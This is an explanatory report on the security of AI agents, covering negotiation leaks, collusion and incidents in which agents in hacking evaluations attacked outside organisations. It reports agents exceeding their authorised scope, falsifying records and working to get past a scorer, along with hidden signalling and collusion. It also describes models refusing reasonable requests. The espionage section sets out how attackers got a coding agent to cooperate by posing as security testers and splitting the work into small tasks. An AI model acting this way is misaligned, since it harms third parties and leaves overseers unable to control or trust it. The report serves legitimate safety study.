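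Otsuka and colleagues conclude that agent identity needs a new design from first principles and that engineering alone will not close the gaps, while NIST's specialists argue that existing standards are the right foundation. The two groups are partly addressing different problems. Existing tools could have prevented the server purchase above the $10,000 limit, and short-lived tokens bound to keys would make thefts like the one at Drift harder. But no existing standard can prove that an agent understood its instructions or will follow them. A hijacked agent still has its real identity and a valid token, so its order would pass the supplier's checks even if a stranger's text had caused it.

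### What agent payments prove

Payment companies have a narrower problem, because a payment has a fixed amount and a known recipient. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets the merchant and the banks involved recognise that an agent made a purchase. This solves the borrowed-login problem but does not show that the agent bought what the cardholder wanted.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to record what the user wanted. As South described it in 2025, the user first signs an intent mandate, which sets out the instructions, and later a cart mandate, which approves a particular purchase. For tasks approved in advance, the agent can create the cart mandate itself if the purchase meets the conditions exactly.

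The table compares these payment schemes with other ways of identifying an agent. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for cryptographically signing an agent's web requests.

| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Which running program sent the request | Whether its principal permitted the action |
| Web Bot Auth | Which company's agent platform is visiting a website | Which user the agent serves, and what it may do |
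| OAuth token naming user and agent | Who delegated authority, to which agent, and with what scope | Whether a thief is using the token, unless it is bound to a key |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | That an authorised agent made the payment | Whether the purchase matched the cardholder's wishes |
| AP2 mandates | Which conditions or purchase the user signed | Whether the agent chose well within those conditions |

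How much a mandate protects its signer depends on its wording. If a forged quote persuades the hospital's agent to pay a new bank account, the payment service has a reason to refuse if the mandate names the correct recipient, but not if it sets only a maximum amount. A signature also shows only what the principal approved when signing. An intent mandate for $20,000 would still carry a valid signature after the company had cut its limit to $10,000, so the payment service would need to check that the mandate was still in force before paying.

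## What can go wrong when agents represent organisations with conflicting interests?

A supplier's agent can prove its identity, hold a valid mandate and contain no malicious code, and still cost the hospital money. It can ask for information that the hospital would rather keep private, make false claims, wait until the hospital is short of gloves, or bargain better than the hospital's agent. None of this requires a software flaw, a stolen credential or the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. The supplier's agent can ask about the hospital's budget openly, because that question is a normal part of a sale.

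An agent negotiating for one party can end up helping the other. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) traces this problem to training that rewards models for deferring to whoever they are talking to. This suits a chatbot that talks only to its principal, but a negotiating agent also talks to the other side. In the paper's example, an agent is asking $15,000 for a used car. The owner would accept as little as $12,000 and has told the agent not to reveal this or how keen she is to sell. The buyer asks for the lowest price, and the agent answers $12,000. The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500 in cash. The agent accepts and adds that the owner seems "pretty motivated".

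### Security breach or bad deal?

A security breach occurs when an agent reveals or does something its principal did not authorise. In market harm, every agent stays within its authority, but somebody still pays too much or receives too little. A security team can investigate a breach, whereas market harm is mostly a matter for contracts, consumer law and competition authorities.

| What the supplier's agent does | Kind of harm | Who loses |
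|---|---|---|
| Gets the hospital's agent to reveal its maximum price | Security breach | Hospital |
| Persuades the hospital's agent to cancel an order with a rival | Security breach | Hospital and rival |
| Invents a shortage, so the hospital pays more but stays within budget | Market harm, possibly fraud | Hospital |
| Bargains better without lying | Market harm at most | Hospital |
| Keeps prices high in step with another supplier's agent | Market harm | Every buyer |

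One negotiation can involve both, as when a supplier extracts the hospital's maximum price and then charges it.

### Secrets lost in conversation

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) measured how often one agent can talk another into revealing private information. An assistant worked with a service provider's agent to plan a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package for one of 12 invented users. The assistant could read the user's emails, calendar, and financial and medical records. The provider's agent made 611 attempts to extract private facts, each with a plausible excuse. For example, it asked about a user's retirement plans, saying they would help it find a home for an active lifestyle. GPT-5 then checked the assistant's messages against a list of the private passages.

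Some of the facts had nothing to do with the task, some were relevant but unnecessary, and some were useful only in a less detailed form. An estate agent needs to know that a buyer wants a guest room, but not that their partner's parents visit every month from Vancouver.

The provider's agent also tried 253 times to manipulate the assistant into harmful actions, such as cancelling appointments, sending damaging emails or buying unwanted extras. The table gives the results for travel planning.

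| Model | Attempts that extracted private facts | Attempts that caused a harmful action | Share of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 55% | 97% |
| Grok 3 | 68% | 43% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 33% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 4% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 53% | 18% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 19% | 83% |

Models that completed more of the plan generally leaked more. But Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost as much as GPT-5 and leaked considerably less, so an agent can be useful without leaking as much as GPT-5 did. Claude Sonnet 4 also refused nearly all the harmful actions but gave away private facts in over half of the attempts, so an agent that refuses harmful actions may still leak private information.

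Secrets were easiest to extract when they seemed relevant to the task. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed health information in 96% of attempts to extract it when arranging insurance, but in 50% when buying a house. Even unrelated facts leaked in 58% of insurance attempts and 72% of property attempts.

These rates may understate what a patient attacker could achieve. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, explains that the provider's agent gives up on an attempt after a few turns if the assistant resists. The rates may also overstate the risk to real companies, because the assistants could not check the provider's claims and a real company sometimes could.

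In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. A second model, which had no access to the private facts, tried to infer them from each reply. On average, it recovered 11% of the protected information from Claude Opus 4.8's replies, 19% from GPT-5.5's and 58% from those of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. These figures give more weight to more sensitive facts and measure the share of information recovered per reply, so they are not comparable with the ConVerse success rates. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and the lease terms the user needed. An explicit instruction to be loyal reduced GPT-5.5's leakage to 16% but slightly increased Claude's.

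An agent that refused to discuss anything would leak nothing, but it would be useless. Of the 13 models that Li and Shi tested, nine failed their principals in at most 19.5% of tests. Three failed in at least 53.6%, mainly because they refused reasonable requests, such as summarising the principal's own notes. Prompts and training that reduced leaks tended to increase refusals.

### Lies, patience and known weaknesses

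An agent can also mislead its counterparty to get a better deal. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that falsely claims to have finished a job. They also describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust and then breaks it when the stakes are highest. A supplier's agent might deliver fifty small orders on time, then persuade the hospital to pay in advance for a large one and send nothing. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models readily break public promises when it serves their own interests.

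*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how businesses' false claims affect customers' agents in a simulated market built at Microsoft. The customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, questioned the businesses' agents, and paid for an order. Some businesses advertised fake awards, fake reviews or scare stories about their competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the claims. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable.

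Newer models resist false advertising but can still be manipulated in other ways. In financial-advice tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 changed its recommendations in response to made-up endorsements and false urgency. Across all their manipulation tests, GPT-5.5 chose the right option 84% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 88%, although some of the errors may not have been caused by the manipulation.

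A seller can also exploit a weakness in the buyer's model without lying. In the Microsoft market, every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later offers, but the ratio was 4.5 in the least biased case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A seller that knew about this bias would gain more from replying quickly than from improving its price, and the same tactic would work on every buyer whose agent had the bias.

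Closing a deal is also a poor sign that an agent has bargained well. Suppose the hospital would pay up to $12 for a box of gloves and the supplier would accept $8. If they agree on $11.80, the hospital's agent has gained only 20 cents, or 5%, of the $4 between the two limits. On 400 boxes, the hospital pays $720 more than it would at the midpoint of $10.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* used this measure and found that GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash closed nearly every purchase but captured almost none of the available value. The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash, which did just as badly when it was the buyer, so a stronger opponent cannot explain the result. GPT-4.1 barely negotiated. The other models usually gathered information and pushed back, but still got poor prices. The seller always opened with a price above the buyer's maximum, which may have raised the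 final prices.

An organisation whose agent is weaker than the other side's may get worse deals without noticing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees, and the company ran parallel versions of the market with different models. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was only $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. The participants were colleagues in a friendly market, and some of them lost money without any agent committing a breach.

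Such losses could add up in procurement. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers that were previously too small to negotiate with individually. A systematic error then affects all of those contracts.

A company might also deploy a dishonest agent without asking for one. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training the small model Qwen3-8B to maximise its bargaining gains made it deceptive under several training set-ups. It also found that agents made poor use of an information advantage, and that the less informed side benefited. Knowing the hospital's maximum price may therefore help a language-model seller less than it would help a skilled human, at least until developers train models to use such information.

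### Collusion between agents with different owners

Collusion between agents often harms somebody outside the conversation, unlike bargaining tricks, which harm the other party to the deal. Suppose agents for two glove suppliers agree which of them will offer a hospital the lower price, and how low it will be. If they do this in plain language, either supplier could find the agreement in its logs. But the suppliers profit from it, so they have little reason to look. Reid and colleagues note that most other agent failures harm the organisation that deployed the agent.

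Agents could also hide the agreement. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) studies agents that conceal messages inside ordinary-looking text, a technique called steganography. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which every message was true and harmless on its own, but the sequence of messages coordinated the agents' behaviour. A search for concealed text may miss this kind of collusion, and so could a person who reads the whole conversation.

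The evidence for hidden signalling comes from experiments, not from known cases between companies. Reid and colleagues cite one experiment in which GPT-4o agents developed simple signals while playing repeated games. Hidden collusion would require this ability, but simple signalling in a game falls far short of price-fixing.

When two agents exchange messages, both owners can record them, but neither can see what the other's agent knew, what other conversations it had, or what it did afterwards. A hospital that receives offers from two agents sees only the offers, not any coordination between the agents. Ko and colleagues describe a "split-knowledge cartel", in which one company's agent holds confidential data and another's controls a payment system, so together they can do something neither could alone. If an agent passed on data without its principal's permission, this would be a security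 breach as well as collusion. A ban on all coordination would prevent such cartels, but would also stop a supplier and a carrier from arranging a delivery.

Competing agents can also keep prices high without communicating, if each learns that its rivals will match any price cut. The best-known evidence concerns older pricing software, not language-model agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations which found that margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing algorithms. Language-model agents have also reached prices above the competitive level, but only in simulations. This behaviour harms the market without requiring access to a competitor's systems.

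### Don't human negotiators lie and leak too?

These experiments do not show that agents bluff, betray business partners or let secrets slip more often than people do, because the studies by Gomaa and colleagues and by Li and Shi compared models only with one another. Agents have an advantage over people because a company can test and retrain them against thousands of hostile counterparties before using them. Huang and colleagues used this method to reduce Llama 3.1 8B's leakage from 37% to 6% without noticeably increasing false statements.

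Agents can do damage on a larger scale than people because they can repeat a mistake many more times before anyone notices. If a negotiation takes 20 messages and each takes ten seconds, one copy of an agent can complete 432 negotiations a day. A manager who reviews its deals once a week could find that the agent had repeated the same mistake about 3,000 times.

An agent can also ask more questions than a person would tolerate. Suppose the hospital's maximum price is one of 800 amounts between $8 and $16, to the nearest cent. If the hospital's agent truthfully says whether it could pay a given price, the supplier's agent can halve the range each time and find the exact maximum with ten questions. A human buyer would probably become suspicious, but the hospital's agent might not if it kept no memory between sessions and the supplier's agent asked one question in each of ten sessions.

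A counterparty can learn more without asking further questions by analysing an agent's replies several times. Huang and colleagues had a model analyse the same replies at four different randomness settings. The combined results contained 26% to 39% more of the protected facts than any single analysis.

Deterrents are also weaker for AI agents than for people. Microsoft compares AI agents to lawyers, estate agents and financial advisers, who owe their clients care, loyalty and confidentiality, but an AI agent that breaks these duties has no job to lose. A company can replace a dishonest agent, but the replacement may run on the same model, and the company has little reason to replace an agent whose lies are profitable.

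Customers can punish dishonest sellers by going elsewhere, but agents buying on their behalf may not. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets where sellers, like mechanics, know better than buyers what the buyers need. Over repeated rounds, seller agents often cheated, and buyer agents looked mainly at prices and did not punish the cheating enough to stop it. In single encounters, the agents were also much worse than people at establishing cooperation. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes that marketplace operators impose reputation penalties instead of relying on the agents' own honesty.

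## Can an agent break into another organisation without being told to?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their agents had broken into real outside organisations while taking tests of hacking skill. The agents had been told to break into something, but nobody had told them to attack these organisations, which had no part in the tests. The agents were not obeying hidden text from an outsider, and they had no dealings with their victims.

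In the largest case, about 700 OpenAI agents, most of them looking for a way to cheat, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. Each task specifies one flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

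OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents still needed software packages, which they fetched from Artifactory, an internal service that keeps copies of public software. Many sandboxes shared this service, and it could contact outside servers, so it gave agents a possible route to one another and to the internet.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

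### Warnings from May to July

Agents began misusing Artifactory two months earlier, during training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it could not open, and it tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board, along with some of the forbidden internet access.

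On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' heavy use made Artifactory crash late on 4 July. A second alert, on 5 July, led staff to an unauthorised user account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, and blocked the route the agents had used.

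The monitoring tools had therefore worked both times. Staff fixed the flaw they found, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the agents' messages to one another were. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

### From a message board to Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through another, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. That evening, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and used the service to ask other agents for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works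 for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. They could probably have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained illegitimately. Much of their later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past this scorer, although as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using one.

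One agent with a large computing budget coordinated much of this work and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents tried to replace their target programs with easier ones, and others tried to learn how the scorer worked. In at least 96 transcripts, agents falsified some records of their own actions, although the investigators found only small tests of this. Several agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

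Hugging Face was an attractive target because it hosts records of earlier attempts at similar tests, some in restricted datasets. The table shows how the attack developed.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posts them on the board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A dataset that an agent has uploaded makes a Hugging Face server disclose internal information |
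| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop running at once, including the attack's main coordinators |
| 12 July, 17:28 | Agents copy a private 731 MB file from a user's account to OpenAI's systems |
| 13 July | Agents download private source code, and Hugging Face locks out those that remain |

Once the first server had disclosed its files, hundreds of agents abandoned other work to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for other systems, including the company's internal messaging platform. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server to administrator-level access in several groups of machines.

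The agents also used accounts and systems belonging to other parties. They found a leaked credential for a customer's account at a storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and used the account to store stolen credentials and attack files from 9 to 13 July. They took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open without a login. This gave them a machine outside OpenAI from which to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI found no wider damage at the storage company, and Modal said the attack had not compromised its own platform.

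### How two companies matched their findings

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when the language models it uses to sort security alerts connected several signals that together revealed the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of agents, but the company could not identify the model behind it. The company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. Commercial models had refused the requests because their safety filters could not distinguish the investigators from attackers.

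OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

The discovery began with a separate attack on 19 July, when agents taking ExploitGym broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure and a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests connected to Artifactory. Staff began shutting the test down that day. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the storage account and alerted Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same incident and had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account.

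This was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face. The match relied on evidence from both companies, and OpenAI might have taken longer to look for its share of that evidence if the agents had left its own systems alone. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

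### What the agents wanted

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had a language model analyse the transcripts of 100 that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several motives. Ninety-seven sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions to their tasks or records of earlier attempts, and 21 aimed to help other agents. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%.

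This differs somewhat from OpenAI's account, which describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. Both motives were clearly common, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. But many agents already believed their tasks had no solution, which makes the scorer a more plausible main target.

The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account because it considered this social engineering. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, and none did.

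### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI let the three investigators work at its offices for six days in total and agreed seven questions with them. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which together covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity there from 7 to 13 July. They could not run the research model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly. Their remit did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the break-in or how the behaviour arose in training.

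OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published findings. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment for the work, but OpenAI supplied the computing for it.

Three people could not read nearly all the material, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and they made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them deliberately. The sequence of events is fairly certain because timestamps, files and Hugging Face's own findings support it, but the summaries of the agents' goals are less certain.

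### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own records for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

The first review missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious as these four.

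All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The same outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. These agents worked alone, and unlike OpenAI's, they did not need to exploit an unknown flaw to reach the internet.

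| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after accidentally making its own target unreachable | Assumed that the system belonged to the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
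| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside systems after its target shut down | Decided that the internet was a replica, but stopped when it recognised a real company |

Mythos 5 made the greatest effort. It found instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public directory of Python software. Publishing a malicious package under that name would give it access to the company's computers. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and spent much of the run trying to get one. It also looked for money to pay for a phone number that would let it register. It eventually found a free email service and published the package.

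PyPI removed the package within about an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware, so the number overstates how many ordinary users were at risk. But one scanner leaked its company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database.

Opus 4.7 did the most damage. It obtained several hundred rows of real data from the company it attacked, and in one run it deleted a user's account. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end the task when its target became unreachable, but the command it used failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run.

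### Did the models think they were in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to behave as their developer intends. It reasoned that the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones because Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. It withdrew this explanation after replaying parts of the runs with changes to the text the models saw.

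Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems, but during the run Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1% as real. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise real systems, but it interpreted the same evidence differently once it was pursuing a plan.

Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Adding signs of a real internet at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. A direct statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated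 way to publish the package instead.

Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so more proof made little difference. It acted against the company in about 69% of unaltered replays and 67% of those that included a registration record for an established business. When a notice on the company's system said access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and most of the remaining actions involved only reading information. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 apparently relied on the assumption that it had permission, which it had never checked.

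In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, its newest at the time, had stopped without prompting. The replays weaken that evidence. When restarted from the point where it had originally backed away, the model backed away again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. But when Anthropic gave it a working command for ending a broken task and promised not to penalise it, the model always gave up within four turns of finding its target offline.

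Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to the models' recklessness about harm and their biased reasoning, in which they interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue. The comparisons between replays support this well, although a model that continues from a transcript full of its own attacks may behave differently from one that starts afresh. Tools that examine internal processing gave only weak evidence that the models doubted their own statements. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to its transcripts and staff.

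### The British tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its tests in July. It had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI discovered this when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and it isolated the machines within an hour. AISI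 found no resulting harm, but several attacks failed only because a person was careful.

### Faulty containment or faulty training?

Poor containment is one explanation for these incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames Anthropic's four incidents on the companies and processes that supply tests, rather than on separate failures of its models. The strongest evidence for this view is that all four happened in one firm's exercises. Properly isolating those exercises would have prevented the intrusions.

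But containment cannot explain why the agents attacked outsiders once they were able to. They did so in Anthropic's tests, where internet access was open by mistake, in AISI's, where it was open by design, and in OpenAI's, where the agents got around an attempt to block it. Internet access was also not enough to cause an attack, since the agents attacked no outsiders in 112 of AISI's 122 runs.

AISI's results also suggest that the choice of model matters. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the five other models. The figure for Mythos 5 is inferred from the total of ten runs with unsanctioned actions, since both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurred in a single run. The numbers are small, and errors in some task instructions may have affected the models unequally, but the difference is hard to attribute to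 the network alone.

Training could produce such behaviour by rewarding it. Developers often train agents by giving them tasks and reinforcing whatever earns a high score, so an agent that cheats successfully learns to cheat. OpenAI found examples of this in the training of the models involved. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing it, exploited a flaw in the set-up to reach the original and copied it. Another could not set the time on a social media post as instructed, so it took control of the machine and changed the time directly. Both received a reward. This kind of probing became more frequent over the course of one training run for the research model.

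Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the trained model broke out of simulated sandboxes and attacked simulated outside companies. Before this training, it did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such attacks, but the experiment used an unusual concentration of flawed tasks and does not prove that the same cause explains Mythos 5. Anthropic found some biased reasoning in the transcripts of its training runs, but the rate did not rise during training, and it could not identify a single cause.

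Persistence also appears to have increased the risk, since agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join OpenAI's message board. Impossible tasks had a similar effect. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each solved one. Some of this difference arises because an agent that solves its task stops working and has no reason to ask for help.

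Impossible tasks also explain only some of the cases. AISI found that errors in some task instructions led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules, but agents also took unsanctioned action in runs where they had everything they needed. Vague instructions do not explain every case either. Anthropic's prompts did not say which systems were off limits, but ExploitGym's instructions clearly restricted agents to one flaw, and the agents worked hard to get round that rule.

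The best-supported explanation is that training and task design affect how often an agent tries to break out, while containment determines whether the attempt reaches anyone else. How much each contributed is less clear, because nearly all the evidence about training comes from the two companies that trained the models, and outsiders have not been able to check it. Anthropic's change of mind makes its account more credible, since its original explanation was more favourable to its own models.

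### How far the results apply to commercial agents

An intrusion was more likely in these tests than in ordinary commercial use. The agents were told to hack something, they ran without the usual filters, and some ran for days. OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and most of those in the attack ran on a model it never intended to release.

Normal safeguards would probably have prevented much of the behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its commercial harness and standard instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs examined. Anthropic reports that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and that the automatic reviewer in its coding product would have blocked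 two of them. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's arguments that the internet was simulated.

The companies tested these safeguards on their own products after they knew what had happened, so the safeguards may work less well against an unfamiliar attack. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when many agents are running. If one agent in 100 would attack an outside system without safeguards, about five in 50,000 would still do so with them.

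Commercial agents also encounter impossible tasks, such as a request for a file that no longer exists or an order to a supplier whose website is down. OpenAI's training runs in May suggest that an agent can misuse somebody else's credentials without being told to hack anything. On 13 May, an agent searching for the missing protein file used a Hugging Face user's exposed token. On 26 May, agents in another task unrelated to the July attack found six such tokens and used them to create a storage area on Hugging Face, where they set up a relay that gave them another route to the internet. These incidents were much less serious than the July attack and happened in training, but the agents still used the tokens without their owners' permission.

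Newer models have improved, but the problem remains. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would attack a real company. However, Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation when it published the package on PyPI.

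## How do attackers use agents against many organisations at once?

Attackers can also run their own agents. Such an agent does what its principal wants, unlike a hijacked agent, and has orders to attack its victims, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Many of the victims simply run ordinary software, such as a print server or an online shop, that has a flaw.

Attackers have used scripts for decades to try the same attack on thousands of systems. When a script fails, a skilled person has to work out why, but an agent can do much of that work itself. One attacker can therefore pursue many targets at once and revise failed attempts almost immediately. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists rapid changes to failed requests, faster decisions and the use of newly discovered credentials among the signs that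 an agent is behind an attack.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected spies using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

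People chose the targets. Claude surveyed each target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote attack code, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People also decided when to move from surveying to attacking, whether to use stolen credentials to get further into a target's systems, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

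In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. If each intrusion took four hours and needed ten minutes of attention, one person could oversee 24 at once.

The operators got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the operation into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Most of their tools were freely available, and they wrote code mainly to connect those tools to the model.

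Claude made mistakes that slowed the group down. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its findings. Anthropic considers such mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

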